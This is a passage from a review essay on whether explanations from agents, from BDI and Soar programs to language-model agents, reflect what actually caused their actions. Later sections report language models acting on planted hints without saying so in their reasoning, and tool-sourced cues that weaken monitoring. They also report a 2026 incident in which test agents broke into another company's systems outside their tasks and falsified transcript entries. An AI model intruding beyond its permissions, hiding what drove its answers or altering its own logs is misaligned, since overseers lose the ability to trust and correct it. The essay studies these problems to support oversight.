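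This answer combines a goal with a belief, the format that Kopecka and colleagues' participants rated highest. Both statements are true, and both influenced the decision, since the assistant would not have suggested a lesson on hypos if Anna had known how to recognize one. But both would also be true if the assistant had suggested the nurse. It chose the cartoon because the nurse's diary was full, and the answer leaves that out. Anna's mother may conclude that the assistant considers the cartoon the best way to learn. If she had known about the diary, she could have phoned the clinic and asked for an appointment.

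A survey of parents could make this worse. They might give "the nurse has no free appointments" a low rating because it is disappointing, and a designer who followed the ratings would then remove the decisive reason. The designer might never notice that they were hiding it, whereas the developers of Full Spectrum Command knew what they were hiding when they withdrew the squads' embarrassing explanations.

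The natural reply is that any useful explanation must leave some things out. People don't accuse a doctor of misleading a patient by not mentioning that the pharmacy was open. The assistant's suggestion also depended on the tablet having power and on the cartoon being in Anna's language. If the assistant listed every such condition, her mother might overlook the nurse's diary among them.

This reply is right that leaving something out is not a fault in itself, but it doesn't justify choosing what to include by popularity. People who rate an explanation usually don't know what the designer omitted, so they can't judge whether it mattered. A safer approach is to identify the alternatives the user might reasonably have expected and include the reasons the agent chose its option over them. Winikoff's contrastive filter is meant to do this when the user names the alternative. User preferences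 can then guide the wording and any further detail. The assistant would say, "The nurse has no free appointments this week, so I suggest the cartoon."

A designer could instead keep the popular answer and let users ask for more. But in Kaptein's long-term study, children could press a question mark to get explanations of many quiz questions and tips, and they seldom did. Only three of the 47 children he analysed requested explanations in both of the versions that offered them. If adults ask as rarely, most will never see a decisive reason that the first answer leaves out.

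## How faithful the explanations were

Ratings from parents could not have revealed that the assistant chose its suggestion to Anna because the nurse's diary was full. Finding that out requires comparing what produced the action with what produced the explanation. The table covers five questions about this for each of the main systems. Most of the answers are inferred from how each system works, because few researchers tried to measure how well the explanations matched what produced the actions.

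| System | Did it record the decision at the time? | Did the recorded items cause the action? | What decisive things could be missing? | Could the wording change the meaning? | Did anyone test the answers against behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debrief | Just afterwards | Some did, and replays pick them out | Absent conditions, redundant facts | Only in the names of facts | Yes, by replay, but without an independent check |
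| VISTA | Yes, in a trace | Uncertain, since the reasons come from a design description | Anything the description gets wrong | Yes, developers wrote the reasons | Indirectly, when people looked for the pilot's errors |
| Full Spectrum Command | Yes | Partly, since soldiers also reacted on their own | Reasons for the order of steps | Slightly, in the templates | No |
| OneSAF explanations | Partly, since researchers added some entries by hand | Partly | Motives, triggers of reactions | Yes, in hand-written descriptions | No |
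| Harbers and colleagues' characters | Yes | Yes, for the rule that fired | Order of rules, options ruled out | Yes, in the names of goals | No |
| Winikoff's algorithm | It assumes such a record | Some may not have | Order of plans | Yes, in the English version | No |
| The "why" button | Yes | Yes, for the selected plan | Order of plans, plans ruled out | Yes, in its dictionary | No |
| Yan and colleagues' tool | Yes | Usually, but it can link an action to the wrong goal | Why an outside action failed | Yes, at the higher levels | Only on two planted bugs |
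| Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot | Yes, on adopting a plan | Probably | Preconditions of actions | Yes, in the English version | No |

Only Debrief tests the reasons it gives by changing the facts and observing what the agent does. The BDI systems' designers had an argument that such a test might be unnecessary for their systems.

### Faithful by construction?

A BDI agent's explanations should give the real reasons for its actions if they come from the same beliefs and goals that select those actions. Harbers and colleagues designed their characters on this principle, and van Lent and colleagues expected a planner's behaviour and explanations to match for the same reason.

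Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting arguments of this kind without a test. They were writing about neural networks that process language. Some researchers had considered attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of a network's input, interpretable by design. Later studies cast doubt on whether the weights showed how the network reached its output. They conclude that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it.

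The argument is stronger for a BDI agent than for attention. The robot in Koeman and colleagues' example can use its rubble plan only if it believes it is at position (5,5). The language's interpreter enforces this, so an answer that cites the belief gives a condition that had to hold for the robot to use the plan. An attention weight sets no such condition, because the rest of the network can still use the weighted input in many ways. The argument holds for one plan with one simple condition, provided that the log and the interpreter work correctly.

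An explanation made only of beliefs and goals leaves out the cause of an action when something else determined it. The parcel robot's choice between the lift and the porter may depend on the order of its plans, and a soldier in Full Spectrum Command may shoot by reflex. Neither program stores these causes as beliefs or goals.

The argument also leaves out the code that writes the answer, which can read the right data and still select the wrong item. For example, Yan and colleagues' rule links opening the fridge to the goal of being at the fridge. Kaptein's diabetes assistant picked a learning goal at random, so the child heard a real goal of the task, but not necessarily the most important one.

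The last step, turning data into English, does not affect the agent's behaviour, so nothing in the agent keeps it accurate. For his experiment, Winikoff generated the explanations with software but turned them into English by hand. This may be why the drone's full explanations included the wrong task.

### Two confirmations and no cause

Even if the program did check the fact it cites, "because" usually also implies that the agent would have acted differently without that fact. Johnson uses this idea to define the critical factors that Debrief looks for, but it fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons for an action.

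Take a simulated pilot that fires if either its radar or a second aircraft confirms that the target is hostile. On this occasion, both do. The pilot's state, s, contains five facts: the radar's confirmation (r), the second aircraft's confirmation (c), and the pilot's own speed, altitude and heading, which make no difference to the decision. With D(s) again standing for the decision in state s, deleting the confirmations gives:

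- D(s − r) = fire, because c is still there
- D(s − c) = fire, because r is still there
- D(s − r − c) = hold fire

Deleting the speed, altitude or heading doesn't change the decision either, so after five runs, one for each fact, the single-deletion test has found no cause.

A pilot that fires without confirmation would produce the same five results. An officer who saw only these results could not tell the two pilots apart, although Debrief was meant to reveal such differences.

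Debrief itself might do slightly better. If both confirmations were attributes of the bogey, it would first delete the whole bogey, and the decision would change. That would show that something about the bogey mattered, but Debrief's search through the attributes would find nothing. The chunk from the first replay would presumably include at least one of the confirmations, but Debrief can't read it.

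A program can find the cause by deleting facts in combination. Five facts have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, so a complete search takes 31 runs instead of 5. The decision changes only in the eight runs that delete both confirmations, and the smallest combination that changes it is the pair {r, c}. If the program starts with the smallest combinations and skips any that contain a pair already found, it needs 24 runs.

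The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, reaching 1,048,575 for 20 facts. Testing only single facts and pairs would take 15 runs for 5 facts and 210 for 20, but this would fail for a pilot with three independent sources of confirmation.

Another approach is to keep facts instead of deleting them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe measures that researchers use for language models. Some remove the features an explanation ranks highest, and others keep only those features. If the pilot keeps only one fact in each run, five runs are enough to show that either confirmation alone makes it fire.

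Combining the two tests still doesn't cover every case. If the target must also be in range, the pilot won't fire when it has only one fact, so keeping one fact at a time identifies none of the relevant facts. Deleting one at a time identifies the range but misses both confirmations. Testing each fact separately relies on the assumption that its contribution doesn't depend on the others. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind many methods but don't endorse it. Here, the radar's contribution depends entirely on whether the second aircraft has also confirmed the target.

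### What counts as the cause

Lawyers call the single-deletion idea the "but-for" test. An event passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would have burned it down. Neither dropped match passes the test, since the forest would have burned without it.

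They solve this by allowing the test under a *contingency*, a hypothetical change to some other part of the situation. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first counts as a cause. The same reasoning makes the second a cause too.

In Debrief's notation, for facts that don't influence each other, a fact a is a cause if there is some set W of other facts such that

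D(s − W − a) ≠ D(s), while D(s − W′) = D(s) for every subset W′ of W.

The second condition ensures that setting W aside doesn't change the decision by itself. For the pilot, let W contain only the second aircraft's confirmation. The pilot still fires without it, but holds fire once the radar's confirmation is gone too. The radar's confirmation is therefore a cause, and by the same test so is the second aircraft's. (The full definition also covers chains of events and requires a cause to contain nothing superfluous, so that "dropped a match and sneezed" doesn't count as the cause of a fire.)

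*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later restricted the contingencies so that other facts may be held at their actual values but not changed. Under this version, neither confirmation alone is a cause. The two together are the cause, and each is *part* of it. The search through combinations found the same pair.

*What caused what?* (2017) objects that this gets the logic backwards, because it names a joint cause in the very case where one event would have been enough. In its own account, one or the other is the cause, and it is undetermined which. The accounts also differ in whether they distinguish this pilot from one that needs both confirmations:

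| Account | Either confirmation is enough | The pilot needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | No cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's modified version | The pair is the cause | Each is a cause |
| *What caused what?* | One or the other, undetermined | The pair is the cause |

Philosophers and computer scientists are still proposing alternatives. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the modified version but lists several later ones, including one that defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of facts sufficient for the outcome. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the "right" one.

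An explanation system can avoid the dispute by showing the user how the causes combined: "Radar and a second aircraft both confirmed the target, and either would have been enough." An officer learns more from this than from a list of the two causes, which would also fit a pilot that needed both confirmations.

The order in which the program checks the facts creates another problem. If it checks the radar first and fires as soon as it finds a confirmation, it never looks at the second aircraft's report. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. To identify Suzy's throw as the cause, Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. He then holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, so the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't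 thrown.

Deleting input facts can't show which check came first, because a pilot that checks the second aircraft first would make the same decision in all 31 runs. The pilot's program has to log which check led it to fire. Here a trace provides information that replay alone can't, while in other cases replay shows which entries in a trace mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests also assume that two models make the same decisions only if they reason in the same way, and the two pilots are a counterexample.

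These definitions depend on a model of the situation. Halpern and Pearl point out that oxygen can't be a cause of the fire if no variable in the model stands for it. For the same reason, the order of the parcel robot's plans can't be a cause in a model that contains only the robot's beliefs and goals. Developers have an advantage over forest fire investigators because they can read the exact rules in the program, but they still have to decide what to treat as a variable, as they do when they write Debrief's specification.

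Designers of self-explaining agents have made little use of theories of causation. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) develops a logic in which an action that changes an agent's goals can count as a cause of what happens later, so an explanation can include how the agent came to want something. But Montese (2026) says in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that methods for explaining agents still often have no connection to such theories.

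### What the user studies measured

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgements of how good an explanation is measure its plausibility and should play no part in testing its faithfulness. By this standard, the user studies provide evidence about plausibility, whether they collected naval pilots' opinions of Debrief, novices' choices among firefighter explanations, rankings of the coffee explanations or ratings of the household robots.

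Other studies measured the effects of explanations, such as how much people trusted a system, whether children followed its recommendations, or how quickly a team delivered blocks. These effects may matter more than ratings in practice, but they don't show that a stated reason was the real one either. Trust in a system also tends to rise with general trust in technology, as the survey about SAM found. In Winikoff's 2026 experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the rescue drone.

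Taylor and colleagues' test of VISTA comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because participants had to find errors in the pilot's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg would still not accept it. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so perform better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decided.

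A version of VISTA that displayed invented reasons could help users find errors in the same way, if its sentences were fluent when the pilot flew correctly and garbled when it didn't. Nothing suggests that the real display worked like this, but an improvement in error-finding couldn't have ruled it out.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness because they would not need an explanation if they understood the model. This is convincing for a large neural network, but less so for a BDI program, whose developers can read its plans. The developers of the oil-rig program could have checked the explanations for a sample of decisions against the code. Koeman and colleagues instead report their opinion that the explanations would be useful to the intended users.

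Plausibility is still worth measuring, since an explanation that nobody understands helps no one, but optimizing for it is dangerous. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is better seen as the explainer's aim than as a property of the explanation, and that pursuing it raises an ethical issue. If a designer keeps whichever answers users rate highest, the system may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

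### What explainable agents were supposed to do

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, set out what an agent should be able to explain after a long task that it carried out with little supervision. They require four abilities:

- to explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives, its reasons for choosing among them and what it expected from each;
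- to report what it did at different levels of detail, and relate this to its inferences, goals and plans;
- to explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, what would have been better in hindsight, and what it would have done in other situations;
- to express all this in terms that people understand, such as beliefs and goals.

They knew of no system that had all four. They considered Debrief and Full Spectrum Command the most relevant earlier work and credited both with handling counterfactual questions, but Full Spectrum Command's menu included no "why" or "what if" questions.

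Nearly all the systems in the table attempt the last ability, and several attempt the second, including Yan and colleagues' tool, which gives three accounts of the same episode. The first is much rarer, since most of these agents choose among plans or rules that a programmer wrote in advance. A typical plan library also doesn't store expectations. The parcel robot can report that the lift was working, but not that it expected the lift to be faster, because it never made that prediction.

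The third ability is also largely missing. Debrief can name something the pilot might have done in a slightly different situation, and the earlier version of Winikoff's method could report that the agent had tried another plan and failed. None of the systems in the table reviews a mission and suggests what would have worked better.

None of the four requirements mentions faithfulness. Langley and colleagues do want the agent's memory to include its reasons for choosing one alternative over another, which would fill the gap left by unrecorded plan orders. But their evaluation gives a central role to human judgements, including ratings of clarity and trust, which measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

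One of their proposals is more useful for testing faithfulness. They suggest checking whether people who have questioned an agent can predict what it will do in new situations. If the parcel robot falsely says it chose the porter because the lift was broken, people will expect it to use the lift once the lift is repaired. When it goes to the porter again, their prediction will be wrong, which exposes the false reason. The test would need a comparison group that received no explanation, because some people would guess correctly anyway. None of the user studies of these systems included such a test.

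### Has anyone measured faithfulness directly?

To test faithfulness directly, a study would take many decisions by a working agent, change both the facts its explanations cite and the facts they leave out, and count how often the action changes. I found no such study of a BDI or Soar agent, even from 2025 or 2026, though one may well exist.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) covers behaviour trees, a related type of program that organizes a robot's conditions and actions into branches. The method answers contrastive questions about the robot's decisions. The researchers compare it with a language model that explains the same kind of robot, and they note that the language model's explanation is not guaranteed to match the tree's reasoning.

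*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) measures what it calls faithfulness. Human evaluators check whether a written account of an agent's behaviour matches the execution trace, using human annotations of the trace. The paper also compares their scores with those of a language model that sees only a structured summary. The check can catch an account that invents or omits a step, but it can't show which logged facts caused a decision. The false explanation about the broken lift could therefore still pass if the log contained the lift's condition.

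Winikoff's thousand random trees could not have served as a direct test of faithfulness, because no agent made the choices being explained. His program first picked the action to explain, then marked the conditions true or false so that the action was possible. It set some of the other options' conditions at random, and whenever one of them came out true at a *one* goal, the explanation included a statement that the agent preferred its own choice, even though no such preference existed. This didn't affect the trees' only purpose, which was to measure the length of explanations.

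A test of faithfulness must also be one that explanations can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about explanations of neural networks. It cites earlier work on methods that can't be explaining anything about a network, because their output stays the same even when researchers randomize the network's weights.

Developers could run a similar check on a symbolic agent by shuffling the conditions of its rules and asking the same questions again. VISTA would still give the reasons in its design description, even though they no longer applied. Debrief's answers should change with the pilot's behaviour, unless it answered from a chunk it had learned before the shuffle.

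## What carries over to language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a command, the tool returns a result, and the model continues from there. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. It can read very much like a BDI agent's explanation, with a goal, some facts and a decision.

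But a language model's text doesn't necessarily determine its action the way the parcel robot's stored goal does. The robot uses its goal to find a plan, and without it would never drive to the porter's desk. When a language model writes "I need to get this parcel to room 312", the same network produces both that sentence and the later command. The sentence may influence the command, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. The command can also be unaffected by the sentence, or depend on something in the input that the model never wrote about.

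The argument that explanations are faithful by construction therefore doesn't apply, and researchers have to establish faithfulness by experiment. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. How much the model's answer depended on its reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

### Planting a hint

A common experiment resembles Debrief's deletion test. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

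In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. As a second method, Young searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

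| What the hint claimed | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
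| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The result for the professor hint depends heavily on the judge. A model might write that a professor favours B, say that it will work the problem out for itself, and then produce a derivation that ends at B. A keyword search counts this as a mention, even though the model never says that the professor's opinion decided its answer.

The models' ranking also depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with keywords and the panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention and possible updates to the model. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general, but both experiments show that models often act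 on a hint without mentioning it.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A rougher keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. Still, anyone who wants to know what influenced such a model needs to see its reasoning as well as its answer.

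Models can reason unfaithfully even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats it as a warning sign when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models that write long reasoning were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### When the cue comes from a tool

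Agents get much of their information from emails, documents and search results rather than from the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information changes what a model mentions in its reasoning.

In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives a cue about the user's politics. The cue is either an explicit summary or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model has to infer the preference. It appears with the same wording either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that the researchers wrote in advance.

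The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 such prompts, plus 100 without a cue. They asked for more than a mention of the cue. To count, the reasoning had to state the decision to fit the answer to the preference. They then calculated how often a model adapted its answer without recording this:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

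If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. They also recorded it less often when the cue came from a tool rather than the user's message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Prompting models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed that gap for seven models, though partly because some recorded less about the user's message. Telling models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

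Some of the gap may come from answers that match the cue by chance. The cues point to each side equally often, so a model that ignores the cue and picks a side will agree with it about half the time. In each condition, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the cue. If models pay less attention to tool results, more of those matches will be coincidences, with no decision to follow the cue for the reasoning to record. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, but this can't remove it entirely. Young's test is stricter because it counts only answers that changed to match the hint.

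Gema and colleagues also had two other models read the transcripts and look for adapted answers. Seeing the reasoning detectably helped the newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the cue was in the user's message. Monitoring may therefore work least well for cues from elsewhere, where agents get much of their information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, roughly how well others can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

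### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach is to train models to answer questions about their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of the answers they would give, and GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) found that models could report how much weight they had learned to give different attributes in a decision. Training made the reports more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of decisions.

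A model might learn to give such answers by learning what models usually do, without special access to itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides evidence against this, because models trained to explain their own computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines another difficulty, which is that training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. The model would then be explaining an earlier version of itself. The hand-written descriptions in the Army's simulations could go out of date in the same way.

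Their main model was Qwen3-8B. They first gave it questions with and without a cue, such as a hint, and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained it to answer a question of the form "If the cue were removed, how would your answer change?" using those results. The training minimized

explanation error + λ × change in ordinary answers

where λ sets how strongly the second term holds the model's behaviour in place.

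The behaviour still changed a little, so in some cases the correct explanation changed too, although the training data contained only the old explanations. With λ = 1, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour in 79% of these cases for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals of requests. With λ = 0, they matched the old behaviour better.

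Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network, from one run into another. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ = 0. This suggests that the explanation draws on some of the same computation as the answer. That resembles a BDI agent, which uses the same goals to act and to explain, much more than similar wording would.

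The question still has to name the cue, so an overseer who doesn't suspect the cue won't ask about it. When asked, the model in effect predicts the result of a deletion test on itself, and the overseer can check the prediction by removing the cue and running the model again. The problem of the pilot with two confirmations also arises here. If two hints are each enough to produce an answer, the model can correctly report that removing either one alone would change nothing.

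### AXIS interrogates a driving simulator

AXIS, a system that explains the actions of simulated cars, revives replay. In one scenario from *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and a user asks why.

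AXIS works in a loop:

1. It converts the recorded drive into text and gives it to a language model with the question.
2. The model requests an experiment. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle do something else from a chosen moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing.
3. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns what the vehicles did, along with a score for the vehicle in question.
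4. The model writes a provisional explanation, then requests another experiment or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final explanation from all the results.

In the example, when the model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so the lane change was a response to vehicle 1. The model then makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, and vehicle 0's scores for safety and efficiency fall. The lower scores are a reason to prefer the left lane. A BDI agent often can't give such a reason because it stores only the order of its plans.

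Debrief works through the facts in the pilot's memory, while in AXIS the language model decides what to try. Letting the model decide shortens the search but limits it to what the model thinks of. In two of the ten scenarios, another vehicle drives irrationally. The models mostly ignored this and never requested an experiment that forced a vehicle to act irrationally, apparently because they assumed that everyone obeys the rules of the road. They also struggled in the three scenarios with hidden vehicles.

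Gyevnár and colleagues compared five language models with and without the experiments, using up to three questions per scenario. The explanations were scored by a sixth model, Claude 3.5, rather than by people. Claude rated their correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an explanation the researchers had written. It also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table gives the result without experiments, then with them.

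| Model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison favours AXIS. The researchers used the explanation from AXIS's best round, which they chose using Claude 3.5's ratings of correctness and preference. The models without experiments had no rounds to choose from, and a real user wouldn't know which round was best. The standard errors for correctness are about 0.3, as large as some of the gains.

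The predictions are a better test, similar to the one Langley and colleagues proposed. Without explanations, Claude 3.5 correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. AXIS explanations from four models helped it predict goals, but with those from three models it predicted fewer next actions correctly. The percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would be only three more correct predictions. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 confused the evaluator by mentioning too many causes. They acknowledge that the results need to be checked with people.

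### Replaying a language-model agent

A planning program drives the cars in AXIS, and the language model only designs the experiments and writes the explanation. Replaying an agent in which a language model makes the decisions is harder. In an earlier version of the AXIS paper, Gyevnár and colleagues (2025) require only that the simulator can force an agent to take certain actions and then continue from a given state. For a language-model agent, somebody would have to save the exact model and everything it had read, and replace its tools with copies so that the replay doesn't send a second email or make a second payment.

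Deleting a fact from what the model has read is also harder than deleting an attribute from Debrief's state. Suppose an agent reads an email about a late delivery, writes "the delivery is late, so I should complain", and then complains. If the researcher deletes the email but leaves the reasoning, the agent can still use the fact. The same problem arose in Debrief when its pilot restored a belief that Debrief had removed. The researcher would have to delete the email and have the agent regenerate everything it wrote afterward.

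Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one replay isn't enough. If the agent complains in 70% of runs with the email and 40% without it, the difference is 30 percentage points. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error is about 21 points, so chance could easily hide the difference. With a hundred of each, it is about 7 points. The agent could then accurately explain that the email made a complaint more likely, since it sometimes complained without the email.

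### Which part decides and which part talks

Developers can restore explicit goals by combining a BDI program with a language model. How much those goals explain the agent's behavior depends on which tasks the developers assign to the language model.

In the simplest design, the BDI program makes every decision and the language model only rewords the explanation. The parcel robot's program would supply "lift out of order, porter on duty", and the model would turn this into a friendly sentence. The kitchen robot that shortens its explanations for users who already know part of them uses a language model in a similar way. The model can drop the decisive reason or add a false one, but a developer can find such mistakes fairly easily by comparing each sentence with the facts behind it.

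The language model could also supply the beliefs. If a notice in the lobby says "Lift cleaning today, please be patient," the model might record that the lift is out of order, and the robot would then go to the porter. As with the sleeping bag that a neural network mistook for rubble, the trace would show the recorded belief but not the decisive step, which was how the model interpreted the notice.

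Even less carries over if the language model chooses or writes the plans. When neither the lift nor the porter is available, the model might write a new plan to leave the parcel at the café. The BDI program then checks the plan's conditions and carries out its steps. It can report that it followed the plan, but not why the model chose the café. Any reason the model adds is more written reasoning, so the same doubts about its faithfulness apply.

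### Debriefing after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tried to establish why the agents did it, among other things. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

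METR worked mainly from records, as officers do in an after-action review. It had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the test's automatic scoring worked.

The investigators could not question the main model involved or replay its decisions, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. But the written reasoning showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Such an admission is useful evidence, although the hint experiments show that its absence proves little.

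METR estimates that agents deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts, a problem that Debrief's designers never had to consider. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot. It found no sign of more extensive falsification but couldn't rule it out. An agent that can alter its own trace can also alter any explanation later drawn from it, so the log has to be kept where the agent can't change it.

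There was also far too much to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent failed to point out that an action was plainly deceptive. An account that repeats an agent's own justification may be misleading even if it matches the transcript perfectly.

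The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants fuller investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced it. For a BDI agent, the corresponding question is why a programmer wrote the plan, which the agent's trace can't show either.

### Can explicit goals support oversight?

Explicit goals are useful because people can check them. If a program can act only when it has a recorded goal and certain beliefs, an inspector can read those conditions, compare them with the log, and change one to see whether the action changes. Questioning an agent about a single decision, as Core and colleagues proposed for their rifleman, could then expose a missing check before it causes an accident. A language model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to include the conditions behind its action, and the experiments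 with hints and tools show how often it leaves something out.

The argument against this is that the record covers only what the symbolic part decides. Developers use language models because the models can handle requests that no plan library anticipates. As the work becomes more open-ended, the network makes more of the decision and the recorded goal explains less of it. For example, "help the customer" would be a true goal for almost anything an assistant does, much as "deal with the incident safely" was for the firefighter.

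A record that covers little can still be useful if it covers the most important actions. An office assistant might use a language model to read invoices and draft letters, but send every payment through a small program that checks the amount, the payee and the manager's approval. The program's log would faithfully explain why it allowed a payment. This seems the most workable version of the idea, because the program doesn't have to represent everything the assistant does.

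A recorded goal may explain why a program allowed an action better than it explains why the language model chose it. Suppose the program requires the assistant to state a goal before making a payment, and the model writes "renew the office insurance". The program would have refused the payment without that entry, but the model may have chosen the payment first and then written whatever goal would get it approved. To find out, a developer could change the goal to "cancel the office insurance" before the model chooses its next action. If the model still tries to pay the insurer, the recorded goal probably isn't guiding its choice.
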